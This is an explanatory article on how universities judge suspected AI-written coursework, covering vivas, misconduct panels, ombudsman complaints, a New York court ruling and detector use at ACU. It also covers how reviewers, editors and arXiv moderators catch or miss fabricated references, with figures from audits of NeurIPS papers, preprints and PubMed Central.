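In a viva, examiners question the student about the submitted work. Good answers show that the student understands the work now, but not that they wrote it, since a student can study a chatbot's essay before the meeting. Poor answers don't prove that someone else wrote it, since honest students can forget what they wrote, get nervous, or find it harder to explain an argument aloud in a second language.

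The OIA advises examiners to allow for the time since submission and to ask how the student prepared the work as well as about its content. It upheld a complaint from an international student whose university held the viva long after submission without allowing for the delay, did not share its evidence beforehand and asked only about the subject. The university relied on the viva alone to conclude that the student had not written the coursework. The OIA decided that the student had not had a fair chance to respond and that the panel had not considered all the information it needed.

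Examiners are likely to learn more by asking about sources than by asking general questions about the topic. A student who used an article can usually say where they found it, open it and point to the passage that supports the essay, but a student who cited a nonexistent article cannot, however well they have learned the essay. A student who confused two sources can open the one they meant to cite.

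### The panel

At York, a panel of three academics reads the marker's evidence and the student's response. Nowak, also a panel member, interviewed ten others from the arts, humanities and social sciences in late 2022 and early 2023. ChatGPT came out during that period, and only the last four interviews discuss it. The staff therefore mostly described ordinary plagiarism, but their working conditions are still relevant to AI cases.

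Many felt unprepared at first. One, with five years' experience, recalled not having a clue. Another admitted spending less time on cases than they deserved, and a third warned that the workload could lead to "snap judgements". They also disagreed about how much copied text counted as a lot, though they often discussed cases to reach a common standard.

Panel members depended heavily on Turnitin's plagiarism report, and one said that without it they had almost nothing. When they suspected that a student had paid someone to write an essay, they often had no source to find, and many were reluctant to decide a case from the style alone. Essays written by AI create the same difficulty, but students can now get them free within seconds.

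Fairbairn and Sokol (2026), in *UK universities' academic misconduct procedures are not fair*, report a survey of 12 lawyers. Ten (83%) doubted that procedures adequately protect wrongly accused students, and 11 thought panel members lacked adequate training. The survey cannot show how often panels are unfair, because lawyers mostly see the cases that have gone badly, eight of the 12 had represented only students, and Fairbairn and Sokol work for a practice that represents students in appeals. But ten of the lawyers also said that universities do not engage adequately with students' evidence, and the OIA found the same failing in several of its AI cases.

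The two Connecticut decisions suggest that panels can reason too mechanically even when they clear a student. The written reasons were identical except for the names of the class and the paper, and still contained the words "there is or is not a preponderance of the evidence".

### Appeals, the ombudsman and a court ruling

An appeal usually tests how the university reached its decision, so a student can win even if nobody establishes who wrote the essay. In four of the five cases about alleged AI use that the OIA has summarised, the student won at least a reconsideration. The ombudsman chooses which cases to summarise, so these don't show how often students succeed. Of all the complaints the OIA closed in 2025, 20% ended in the student's favour, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*. The average case took the OIA 81 days, on top of the time the university had already taken.

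In the sixth complaint, an MBA student ran the feedback on a dissertation through a detector and claimed that AI had written part of the feedback. The OIA did not uphold the complaint.

In January 2026 a New York court annulled a finding against Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University. Turnitin had given his history essay an AI score of 100%. His parents had run it through two other detectors, which gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The university had required him to attend a plagiarism workshop and had rejected his appeal.

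In *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, the judge, Marber (2026), had to decide whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily or broken its own rules, not whether Newby had used AI. Marber found that an email from the professor had undermined the charge. The professor had expected the integrity office to reach its own decision, and told Newby that the office's system seemed to hold students responsible unless they contested the claim again. The university had also denied Newby an adviser of his choice and ignored the results from the other two detectors. The official who issued the finding then decided Newby's appeal.

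Marber faulted Adelphi for ignoring detector results that favoured the student. The ruling does not establish that detectors are unreliable or that universities may not use them. A university with the same detector score and a fairer procedure might have won. An Adelphi spokeswoman told Newsday that the university was evaluating the decision.

### Australian Catholic University

Australian Catholic University had more referrals in 2024 than its staff could handle promptly. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025), a report for the Australian broadcaster ABC, cited internal documents that recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct that year, about 90% of them related to AI. Tania Broadley, a deputy vice-chancellor, called these figures "substantially overstated". She said the university had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals,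 and that about half of confirmed breaches involved AI, including AI-produced references.

These figures are hard to reconcile. If 90% of 6,000 referrals were about AI, only about 600 were about anything else, so at most 600 confirmed breaches were unrelated to AI. If those were half of all confirmed breaches, the total was at most about 1,200. About 1,500 referrals were dismissed. That leaves some 3,300 that must have ended in another way, such as informal guidance, or have still been open. Otherwise the documents overstate either the number of cases or the share about AI, as the university's reply implies. In either case, the one-quarter dismissal rate covers all referrals, not just those about AI, and the university would not say how many students it had wrongly accused of using AI.

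Broadley said that ACU immediately dismissed any case in which the score from Turnitin's detector was the only evidence, but emails and documents that the ABC obtained indicate that the university regularly relied on the Turnitin report alone. A paramedic student whose essay scored 84% asked for further evidence and received a copy of the essay without the highlighting. The student had supplied dozens of pages showing how they had worked. Integrity officers also asked students for notes and internet search histories, a practice that Broadley said had ended.

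Delays harmed even students the university eventually cleared. One nursing student waited six months while her transcript was marked "results withheld", and she believes this contributed to her missing out on a graduate job. The university told another student that ten weeks was well within the time allowed for issuing an infringement notice, and cited the number of referrals and a staff shortage. Broadley acknowledged that investigations had been too slow and said they had since improved.

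ACU (2025) announced on 12 March 2025 that it would switch off Turnitin's AI detector on 17 March, initially as a pilot. Lecturers must now support a referral with other evidence. In minor cases they can make a finding of poor academic practice themselves, which saves the student a long wait but gives more power to the person who raised the suspicion.

### How many students universities catch

The Guardian's *Revealed* (2025), the best-known national count of AI cheating in the UK, is now mainly of historical interest. It found almost 7,000 proven cases in 2023–24, or 5.1 per 1,000 students, up from 1.6 per 1,000 the year before. Figures up to May 2025 suggested about 7.5 per 1,000 for 2024–25. Proven plagiarism fell from 19 to 15.2 per 1,000 between 2022–23 and 2023–24. The newspaper asked 155 universities for data and 131 supplied some, but more than 27% of those that responded did not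 yet record AI misuse separately.

Proven cases are probably a small share of the total. In the Higher Education Policy Institute's 2024 survey, 3% of undergraduates said they had put AI text straight into assessed work, about six times the rate of proven cases. The two figures cover somewhat different groups, but the gap is too large for that to explain most of it.

Most newer figures come from individual universities, and some universities cannot easily produce them. The University of East Anglia would have to read 1,473 case files to identify those about AI, according to its *Academic misconduct by category and policies on Artificial Intelligence*. The next table gives the numbers of investigations and findings from the University of Hull (2024), The Boar (2025) on the research-intensive Russell Group universities, and No5 on an unnamed London university.

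| University | Period | AI cases investigated | Upheld | Still open | Share of closed cases upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 2022–23 | 85 | 56 | 12 | 77% |
| Hull | 2023–24, to 25 April | 84 | 39 | 28 | 70% |
| Russell Group, average of those with records | not given | 74 | 51 | not given | 69% |
| London university | 2024–25 | 32 | 17–22 | not given | 53–69% |

The last row is a range because No5 reports that 17 students were disciplined and that the university ended the studies of five, but doesn't make clear whether the five are among the 17. Twelve of Hull's cases from 2022–23 were still open in April 2024. In most rows, roughly a quarter to a third of the completed investigations ended without a finding against the student. Some of those students had probably used AI, and panels may have found some students guilty who hadn't used it.

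The number of cases also depends on who reports them. Of the 105 AI cases at Connecticut since 2022, 51 came from the history department, and 33 of those involved a single worksheet. The department's head attributes the high number to its strict stance on AI.

### Firm enforcement and due process

One argument for firmness is that cheating harms honest students. *The Perfect Storm*, a 2026 report by Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, quotes a student who found it disheartening to spend a long time on work that friends said had taken them four minutes. 凤凰网's *高校AI作弊泛滥成灾！线上考试形同虚设，学位含金量大跳水* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, summarises a report by Phil Newton of Swansea University for the think tank Policy Exchange. In the report's foreword, the former business secretary Vince Cable argues that AI cheating devalues degrees and is unfair to students who follow the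 rules. Newton wants universities to stop unsupervised online exams immediately, which would prevent some cheating without anyone having to prove it afterwards.

Supporters of due process are more concerned about whom a strict system catches. Oldham (2026), an academic integrity lead at the Open University and the University of Glasgow, reports in *Rigour and warmth are not a trade-off* that universities are investigating disabled students for using writing aids that the students' support schemes recommended. Oldham also reports that most suspicious work turns out to reflect a gap in learning, and argues that detectors mainly flag students who write differently. Recent tests of the best detectors do not clearly support that last claim, but the problem with recommended writing aids would remain even if detectors were perfectly accurate.

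Fear of accusation also changes how honest students write. *The Perfect Storm* describes students who add deliberate mistakes to make their writing seem human and hesitate to declare even permitted AI use. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag. If students stop declaring permitted use, universities lose one of the few kinds of evidence that do not require guessing who wrote a text.

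British universities mostly present their AI policies as educational. HEPI's *What UK university AI policies actually do* (2026) counted keywords in 96 policies and classed 83 as mainly about education and four as mainly about detection. *Keeping the learning real in the AI age requires coordination* (Abrahams and McVitty, 2026) also describes a shift from detecting misconduct towards supporting students and redesigning assessment, although Abrahams works for Studiosity, which sells study support to universities. But a policy's wording is weak evidence of how panels behave, and Wonkhe's review of the misconduct procedures themselves is less reassuring.

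## What peer reviewers catch and miss

A student's essay usually has one marker, but a research manuscript goes to several specialists before publication. A fabricated reference in a published paper has therefore normally got past at least two or three people who know the subject.

### The reviewer's job

Editors and conference chairs ask reviewers to judge whether a study is valid, original and good enough to publish. *Improving transparency and scientific rigor in academic publishing* recommends that reviewers concentrate first on the design and execution of the experiments. Reading the manuscript and writing a report that recommends acceptance, revision or rejection typically takes several hours, which reviewers fit in around their own research. They look at the reference list mainly to see whether the authors have overlooked important earlier work, which they can do without checking that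 every listed source exists.

Checking that every cited work exists would make reviewing take much longer. The median paper in the audit by Sakai and colleagues had 39 references. Looking them all up would take 78 minutes at an assumed two minutes each, and difficult references take far longer. For *GhostCite*, 16 people needed about a month to check 2,530 references that its software had flagged. Sakai and colleagues add that reviewers for language-technology conferences often have to assess many papers on unfamiliar topics, and that a conference may reject a reviewer's own submissions if the reviews are late.

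*GhostCite* also includes a survey of researchers, in which 23 of the 30 who answered as reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly, and 24 had never suspected a fabricated reference in a submission. The sample is small, and thorough checking may be even rarer than these answers suggest, because people tend to overstate their diligence. Ignorance of the problem doesn't seem to be the reason, since 41% of the respondents who used AI said they met fabricated references often or very often. But 86 of the 94 respondents held authors mainly responsible for accurate citations, and only three held reviewers responsible. Asked what they do about a suspicious reference, 44% said they check it privately or ignore it, so editors may never hear about some of the fabrications that reviewers notice.

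### Experiments with planted errors

Reviewers also miss many of the errors they are supposed to look for. *The Peer Review Process* describes a 1998 study in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper. No reviewer found more than five, and the 221 who sent in reports commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no difference, and neither did making reviewers sign their reports.

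In 2008 Schroter and colleagues published a larger experiment, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *The BMJ*. They sent each reviewer three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. Between 418 and 522 reviewers assessed each paper. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, the reviewers found an average of 2.58 to 3 of the nine major errors. Some reviewers had received training, which had only a small effect.

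Having several reviewers helps, but not enough to make up for a low individual rate. If each of n reviewers has a chance q of noticing an error, and they work independently, the chance that at least one notices it is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each reviewer independently has a probability q = 1/3 of catching an error, roughly the rate for major errors in the *BMJ* experiment, there is a 70% chance that at least one of three reviewers will catch it. Real panels probably do worse, because reviewers tend to miss the same subtle errors. None of these experiments planted fabricated references, so they don't provide an estimate of q for that kind of error. If q were 5%, three reviewers would catch a given fabrication only 14% of the time.

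### NeurIPS 2025

The best-documented case of fabricated references getting through peer review is NeurIPS 2025, one of the leading AI conferences. In computer science, such conferences publish full papers, which researchers value as highly as journal articles. NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions to its main track and accepted 5,290, each assessed by at least three reviewers. The conference's board says it had told reviewers to flag fabricated references that year, in a statement quoted by Goldman (2026) in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*.

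GPTZero ran its reference checker on 4,841 of the papers accepted to NeurIPS 2025. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues say that the company found hundreds of fabricated references, and they list 100 that a person confirmed. They give the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another, though their list covers 51 papers. Either number is about 1.1% of the papers scanned.

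GPTZero sells this checker, and the article recommends it to authors, reviewers and conference chairs, so the company benefits if the problem looks large. But it published every reference on the list with a reason for rejecting each one, so other people could check its work.

Stringhini and Blackburn (2026), in *Is This the Real Life?*, checked the references in 50 of the papers with a free tool they had built, then searched by hand for whatever it flagged. By then the published papers contained corrections to 26 of the 100 references GPTZero had listed. The researchers confirmed that 71 of the other 74 were faulty, and their software had misread the titles of the last three. They also found 36 faulty references that GPTZero had not listed, so its count is too low even for the papers it named.

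Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 references by what was most obviously wrong with them.

| Main fault | References | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Everything invented | 66 | An article in the "International Journal of Financial Technology", which does not exist |
| Real and false details mixed | 27 | A real paper on AI reasoning, with two authors missing, one added and the wrong conference |
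| Real identifier, wrong paper | 4 | A preprint number that opens a paper with another title and other authors |
| Unfilled placeholder | 2 | A paper by "Firstname Lastname and Others" |
| Plausible title only | 1 | A paper that a real researcher could have written but did not |

Some of the 27 mixed references, including one with an entirely false author list, cite real papers that a reader could still find from the title, so not all of the references counted here are strictly fabricated.

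Ansari argues that the references got through because each passes the quick checks a busy reviewer might make. The titles suit the field, some of the links work, and many of the names are familiar. One paper on fair selection cites "Occupational choices and the gender wage gap" by Claudia Goldin in the *American Economic Review*. Goldin is a famous economist who studies the gender wage gap, so a reviewer who recognised her name would have had little reason to look further. The volume and page numbers are real but belong to an unrelated article.

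Ansari's main finding, that all 100 references combine at least two kinds of deception, follows from the method. Ansari gave every reference both a main category and a second one, so none could be recorded as having only one fault. Ansari also classified the references alone and did not ask any reviewers what they had looked at. Six of the 100 contained placeholder text, such as "AnotherAuthor Zhang" or a preprint number ending in "XXXX", which anyone reading the list would have noticed. For those six, the more likely explanation is that nobody read the list closely.

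Ansari suggests that a model picked up one of the fabrications, "Neuralrgb-d", from another paper in its training data. But that paper is a preprint on a method called NFL-BA, which is also the subject of the NeurIPS paper with the fabricated reference. The preprint is probably an earlier draft of the same work, in which case the reference was left over from the draft.

Of the affected papers on GPTZero's list, 22 have one fabrication, 25 have two, and the other four have between four and 13. The papers that Stringhini and Blackburn checked had an average of 53 references. If one of 53 references were fabricated, a reviewer who looked up five at random would find it only 9% of the time, and at least one of three reviewers doing this independently would find it about a quarter of the time.

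### Why other audits find more

| Audit | Papers | What counted | Confirmed by | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Nonexistent works, altered titles or authors | People | 1.1% with at least one |
| *GhostCite* | 14,607 from eight AI and security conferences, 2025 | Titles with no close match | People | 1.6% with at least one |
| Sakai and colleagues | 10,606 from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | No such work, or at least two details wrong | People | 2.6% with at least one |
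| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 | Nonexistent works, largely wrong author lists | A language model | About 5% with at least two |

The third row covers only the 2025 papers in Sakai's audit of language-technology conferences. The share of affected papers rose from 0.3% in 2024 to 2.6% in 2025, and reached 3.7% at EMNLP, the last conference of the period. These figures are lower bounds. Denny and colleagues found a similar share, 2.3%, at SIGCSE TS 2026, a conference on computing education.

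At ACL 2025, 0.8% of main-conference papers were affected, compared with 3.8% of workshop papers. Main-conference reviewers may have caught more fabrications, or the authors accepted there may have been more careful. At EMNLP a few months later, the gap was smaller, at 3.3% compared with 5.3%.

The highest figure comes from *Phantom References*, in which Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) ran the reference checker RefChecker on the final versions of papers from NeurIPS, USENIX Security (a computer security conference) and two other AI conferences. In 2025, about one in twenty NeurIPS and USENIX Security papers had at least two references that the study classes as likely fabricated. Some award-winning papers also had likely fabrications. GPTZero's list includes 29 papers with two or more fabricated references, or 0.6% of the papers it scanned. The two estimates for NeurIPS therefore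 differ by a factor of about eight.

Different definitions probably explain only a little of this gap, because both teams counted real papers with badly wrong author lists. The definitions explain more of the difference from *GhostCite*, which compared only titles and so would have accepted a real paper with invented coauthors.

How each team confirmed its cases probably matters more. GPTZero says it found hundreds of fabrications but published only 100, all of which a person had checked. RefChecker's verdicts come from software. According to the tool's documentation (Russinovich, *RefChecker*), it first picks out suspicious references, such as those it cannot find in three databases or whose cited authors match the record less than 60% of the time. A language model then searches the web for each one and classifies it as likely fabricated or not.

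Even a very accurate tool can wrongly flag about one paper in twenty. Suppose it wrongly calls 0.7% of genuine references fabricated, and its errors are independent. If each paper has 53 genuine references, about 5% of papers would get at least two false flags. Stringhini and Blackburn's checker wrongly flagged 23 references in the NeurIPS papers over mismatched author lists alone.

But false flags are unlikely to explain the whole RefChecker result. Russinovich's team found that rates rose at several conferences after ChatGPT's release, and a constant rate of false flags would not produce that rise. The true share for NeurIPS 2025 is probably somewhere between GPTZero's figure and RefChecker's.

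Some invalid references have nothing to do with AI. The *GhostCite* audit found invalid references in 0.76% to 0.98% of papers each year from 2020 to 2024, a period that began before ChatGPT's release. One 2022 security paper cites "Heimdallr", a 2021 conference paper that does not appear in that conference's proceedings. The most common invalid reference, a garbled title for a real paper, appeared in 16 papers and may have come from a website's citation button. The increase to 1.6% in 2025 is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than the 1.6% itself.

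### Whether a fabricated reference discredits a paper

The NeurIPS board accepted that 1.1% of papers might have incorrect references because of language models, but said the papers' content was "not necessarily invalidated". For example, an author might have given a model a partial description of a real work and asked it to format the reference.

One reference on GPTZero's list seems to fit this explanation. It cites a nonexistent paper called "Mineclip", with Mehdi Azabou as first author. The researchers who cited it told GPTZero they had made a mistake in generating the reference and had meant "Mine your own view", a real paper by Azabou and others. So a reference can replace a genuine source even when its title and most of its authors are invented.

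Spinellis (2026), in *A controversial proposal for hallucinated references*, quotes a colleague who calls fabricated references "very much typos" that leave a paper's conclusions intact. Spinellis takes this as a sign that many citations are there only for show. A long reference list used to show that authors knew the literature, but it is now weak evidence of that because a chatbot can produce one in seconds. Spinellis wants conferences to ask for fewer references, each tied to a specific claim, and notes that Einstein's paper on special relativity had none.

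Ansari rejects the comparison with typos because a reader can still find a work despite a misspelled name, whereas a reference to a nonexistent paper leaves the claim without support. This is a good reply when the claim depends on the source, but it is weaker when a paper cites five works for something that everyone in the field already accepts.

The most direct reply to the board was a post by Jessica on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog. *Machine learning research is not serious research* argues that conferences should treat fabricated references like fabricated experimental results, even if they are accidental and the rest of the paper is sound. Jessica reasons that AI researchers know models invent sources, so those who don't check evidently don't consider it a priority, and that authors will keep taking the risk if a conference suggests the damage is small. Jessica doesn't much mind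 whether NeurIPS allows corrections to the 2025 papers, and cares more about the signal to future authors.

Jessica also describes how such an accident happened to a friend. Shortly before a deadline, the friend gave a model a list of correct references and asked it only to fix the formatting. The model added a nonexistent paper, supposedly by the friend and some famous researchers. The friend was careless not to reread the list, but the error isn't evidence about the quality of the research.

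Stringhini and Blackburn, who have both chaired conferences, think nothing in a paper with fabricated references can be trusted. Their best argument is that if a model wrote a sentence and then invented a source for it, replacing the source leaves in place a sentence that may still be false. An editor can check whether the new source supports the sentence as written. "Mine your own view" might pass that check, but a source the authors looked for only after someone caught the error might not.

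Sakai's group opposes immediate penalties for authors, because a fabricated reference may come from a reference manager or Google Scholar. Naddaf and Quill report that Mohammad Hosseini and David Resnik, who study research ethics, propose judging a fabricated reference by how the paper uses it. In a literature review or a study of citations, the cited works can be the data, so inventing one amounts to inventing data. In other papers, Hosseini would still require a public correction.

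The board's claim about individual papers is correct, since a bad entry in the bibliography doesn't invalidate a proof. But an editor also needs to know how often a fabricated reference comes with more serious problems. Chris Graf of Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it usually does. GPTZero's chief executive told Goldman that about half of the affected NeurIPS papers were probably AI-generated or made heavy use of AI. That estimate seems to come from the company's own detector, and AI-written prose can still report sound results. None of the audits tested whether the results in affected papers were less reliable than those in other papers.

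### How much reviewers catch

An audit of accepted papers can find only the fabrications that reviewers missed, so it can't measure how many they caught. If 1.1% of NeurIPS submissions contained fabricated references, reviewers may have stopped none of them. If 5% did, and those papers were otherwise as likely to be accepted as the rest, reviewers must have stopped nearly four in five to bring the share among accepted papers down to 1.1%.

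Submissions seem to contain many more fabrications than published papers. Grounded AI told Naddaf and Quill that its checker flags about ten times as many problematic references in publishers' submissions as in published work. But reviewers' detection of fabrications can't explain all of the difference. Editors turn away many manuscripts before review, and reviewers may reject a weak paper for its methods without noticing that some of its sources don't exist.

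Other evidence suggests that reviewers can miss fabrications even in papers they rate highly. Ansari mentions that GPTZero found more than 50 fabricated references in papers still under review for ICLR 2026, and some of those papers had an average rating of 8 out of 10. For accepted papers, the audits may overstate how many errors reviewers missed, because authors can add references when they revise their papers after acceptance.

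Godlee's method could directly measure how often reviewers catch fabricated references. Researchers would add a few to test manuscripts, send the manuscripts out for review and count how many reports mention at least one. NeurIPS could also make a rough estimate from its own records by counting the fabricated references its reviewers reported in 2025, after it told them to look.

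## What editors and moderators stop, correct or let stand

An editor decides what happens to a manuscript, with advice from reviewers. The editor can reject it before review (a desk rejection) or ask the author about a doubtful reference. After publication, the editor can correct the paper or retract it to warn readers not to rely on it.

### Screening at submission

Alison Johnston, who uses plagiarism software to check references for the *Review of International Political Economy*, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected 25% of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because they contained fabricated references. She did not run such checks before 2025. One month at one journal is a small sample, and the journal's usual rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 35% because of sampling error alone.

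The publisher Frontiers screens submissions on arrival with its own AI tool, which flags possible problems with the references in about 5% of manuscripts. The tool also looks for irrelevant and retracted works, and Frontiers says some of the references it flags turn out to be fine, so the 5% is not a rate of fabrication.

林 (2026), in *追问“幽灵文献” 对话《柳叶刀》副主编*, interviewed Sabine Kleinert, the deputy editor responsible for research integrity at the *Lancet* journals. The journals use software to check new submissions for duplicated text and for references that cannot be confirmed in databases, and editors cross-check references again later. Kleinert said the software can miss realistic fabrications, so the editors look into doubtful references themselves. They will reject a paper for fabricated references even after accepting it.

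### Rejecting a manuscript or asking the author

Publishers differ over what to do with a submission that contains a fabricated reference. Springer Nature told Naddaf and Quill that it withdraws such submissions. Sage and Taylor & Francis may let the author revise if the errors don't affect the conclusions or suggest wider misconduct, and Wiley may ask the author to clarify minor problems. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it usually rejects a manuscript if the suspect references are more than a small part of the list or seriously affect the work. Taylor & Francis publishes Johnston's journal, but she is stricter and doesn't let authors resubmit work in which she finds a fabricated reference.

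Querying the author protects those whose genuine references the software has wrongly flagged, though the editor then has to check any replacements the author sends. Rejecting the manuscript spares the journal that work, but the author can submit it to another journal, where an editor has to find the fabrication again. Natalie Khalil, whose company Reviewer3 offers AI peer review, told reporters that papers turned away by preprint servers also become somebody else's problem.

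### The audit of 111 million references

Editors' counts of the errors they stop leave out the ones they miss. To study those, Zhao and colleagues collected 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Most of the papers came from servers that post preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. The servers were arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science, law and the humanities). The rest came from PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles.

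The researchers searched for each cited title in Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found matches for 95.1% of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that were not academic works and to reread titles that the software had garbled. That left 1.54% unmatched, and they found some of those in Google Scholar.

Some genuine references always stay unmatched, so the researchers did not try to decide which individual references were fabricated. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out. They took that level as the normal result of misprints and gaps in the databases, and attributed the later excess to language models. If u₀ is the normal unmatched share, u the share in a later month and N the number of references in that month's papers, the estimated number of fabricated references is roughly

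(u − u₀) × N.

| Collection | Excess share of unmatched references, August 2025 | Estimated fabricated references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The data end in August 2025. If the trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 fabricated references that year. PubMed Central accounts for almost two thirds of the August total, and the researchers checked only a tenth of its papers, so the overall figure depends heavily on that sample.

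The method also depends on the normal share of unmatched references staying constant. If authors had started to cite more works that the databases lack, the excess would include genuine references. But the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI writing, which gaps in the databases can't easily explain. The estimate may well be too low, because it counts only nonexistent titles and ignores real titles with invented authors.

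Differences between fields may explain much of the gap between Johnston's 25% and Frontiers' 5%. Johnston edits a social science journal, while Frontiers publishes a lot of biology and medicine, and the excess on SSRN was about seven times that in PubMed Central. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose by 23 percentage points in the worst affected of the four collections, so Johnston's figure looks less like an outlier.

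### What passes moderation on arXiv

arXiv does not carry out peer review. Its volunteer moderators judge whether a submission is a proper piece of scholarship of interest to its field, and whether the author has put it in the right category. 澎湃新闻 (2026), a Chinese news site summarising a report in *Nature*, gives their number as nearly 300 and their workload as about 1,000 papers a day. Auditing reference lists is not part of the job.

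arXiv's moderators stop some fabricated references, but Zhao's team estimates that 78.8% passed moderation. The team obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv had rejected and found that by August 2025 the rate of fabricated references in them was 2.2%, or 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers.

Both can be true because moderators reject only a small part of what arrives. Let r be the share of all submitted references that are in rejected manuscripts. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout, the share of fabricated references that pass is

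(1 − r) / (1 − r + 4.5r),

which equals 78.8% when r is about 6%. By rejecting manuscripts that held about 6% of the references, the moderators would have stopped about 21% of the fabricated ones. They presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults, and the fabricated references went with them.

### Why editors and the audit seem to disagree

Journals leave most fabricated references in the papers they publish. Zhao's team traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions in PubMed Central and found that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. If some of the references counted as fabricated were genuine works missing from the databases, the true figure is a little lower, because editors had no reason to remove them.

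This seems to contradict Johnston's rejection rate and Grounded AI's tenfold difference between submissions and published papers. But the 85.3% covers only preprints that a journal eventually published. Any manuscript that editors rejected for good was missing from the sample. If journals eventually publish a share a of the manuscripts with fabricated references, and each has one, the share of fabrications they keep out of the literature is

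1 − 0.853a.

Editors keep out 91% of the fabrications if they publish 10% of these manuscripts, but only 40% if they publish 70%. The audit gives no estimate of the share they publish.

Grounded AI's figure suggests that a is low, but comparing submissions with publications probably exaggerates how much editors stop. A manuscript that four journals reject and a fifth publishes counts five times among submissions and once among publications, even if nobody removes its fabricated reference. A rejection keeps the fabrication out of the literature only if the author gives up or corrects the reference list.

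A journal's standing is a poor guide to whether its references are sound. Among the biomedical journals, Zhao's team found clearly more fabricated references in the tenth with the lowest scientific impact and clearly fewer in the tenth with the highest. For the journals in between, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear pattern.

### The *Lancet* audit

Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026), in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, tried to identify individual fabricated references. They and two colleagues scanned 2,471,758 open-access papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. Of the 125.6 million references, they kept the 97.1 million that carried a PubMed identifier, a number that leads to a record in the main index of biomedical papers. Software compared each reference with the record under its number and flagged mismatches. Further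 software removed mismatches caused by formatting errors, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, set aside references that merely shortened or reworded a real title. They searched four databases for the remaining references and classed a reference as fabricated if no database contained the work.

They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The Retraction Watch report misprints the first number as 4,406. About one paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The often-repeated twelvefold increase refers to fabricated references per 10,000 papers, which rose from about four in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025.

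Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) reports that 246 of the papers had three or more fabricated references, and that the rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Doctors often rely on reviews instead of the original studies. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, some of the fabricated citations have already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform clinical care.

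Three reviewers who did not know the software's verdicts checked a sample of 500 entries. Its estimated precision was 91%, so roughly one in eleven flagged references is probably not a fabrication. The team did not measure how many fabrications the software missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about its methods.

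The audit probably missed a very large number of fabricated references. A work that doesn't exist has no PubMed identifier of its own, so the audit could find a fabricated reference only if a person or software had attached another paper's identifier to it. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch report suspects that publishers' software adds many of these identifiers by matching references to similar titles. The same reader found a materials science article, outside the audit's scope, with at least nine apparently fabricated references, some attributed to authors named Doe and Smith.

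Papers in Zhao's PubMed Central sample have an average of 51 references, so an excess of 0.27% comes to about 1,400 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in August 2025, about 27 times the *Lancet* figure for the end of that year. Zhao's number may include some genuine works, but *Nature*'s audit, with checks by hand, also found invalid references in at least one publication in about 60, far more than the *Lancet* audit's one in 458. The *Lancet* audit is therefore better evidence that the problem is growing than of how large it is.

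### Correction and retraction

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. The other 45 or so had a correction, a retraction or another notice. Many editors may not have known about the references, since the letter did not appear until May, and some of the papers were only weeks old, so the figure does not show that publishers refused to act.

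Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist in Toulouse who studies fabricated papers, got an alert from Google Scholar that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* had cited him. The reference's title resembled that of one of his preprints, but it listed *Nature* as the journal and gave a DOI that did not lead to the preprint. Cabanac reported it in January 2026 on PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and the journal corrected the reference in March. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that ChatGPT had suggested sources, that the authors had checked them all, and that this one had been included by mistake during drafting and did not affect the conclusions.

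Two weeks after an issue of *Disability Studies Quarterly* came out, a reader told the editors that an article in it credited the reader with something they had never written (Brune, Grushkin and Nebraska Lynch, 2026, *Editors' Introduction*). The editors confirmed the error, checked all 117 footnotes and found five more citations that appeared to be fabricated. The author admitted using AI to generate references to strengthen the article's citations, and the journal retracted the article.

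The journal's records showed that the author had added all six references after the first peer review, so the first reviewers could not have caught them, nor could software that checks references only at submission. The journal now requires a DOI link for every source that has one, so that editors can check the list during copyediting, when it is closer to final.

The editor in chief also wrote to the six falsely cited scholars to apologise and tell them about the retraction. One of them was Sarah Richardson, a historian of science at Harvard. In Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026), Richardson praises the care the editor took and suspects that most such citations never come to light.

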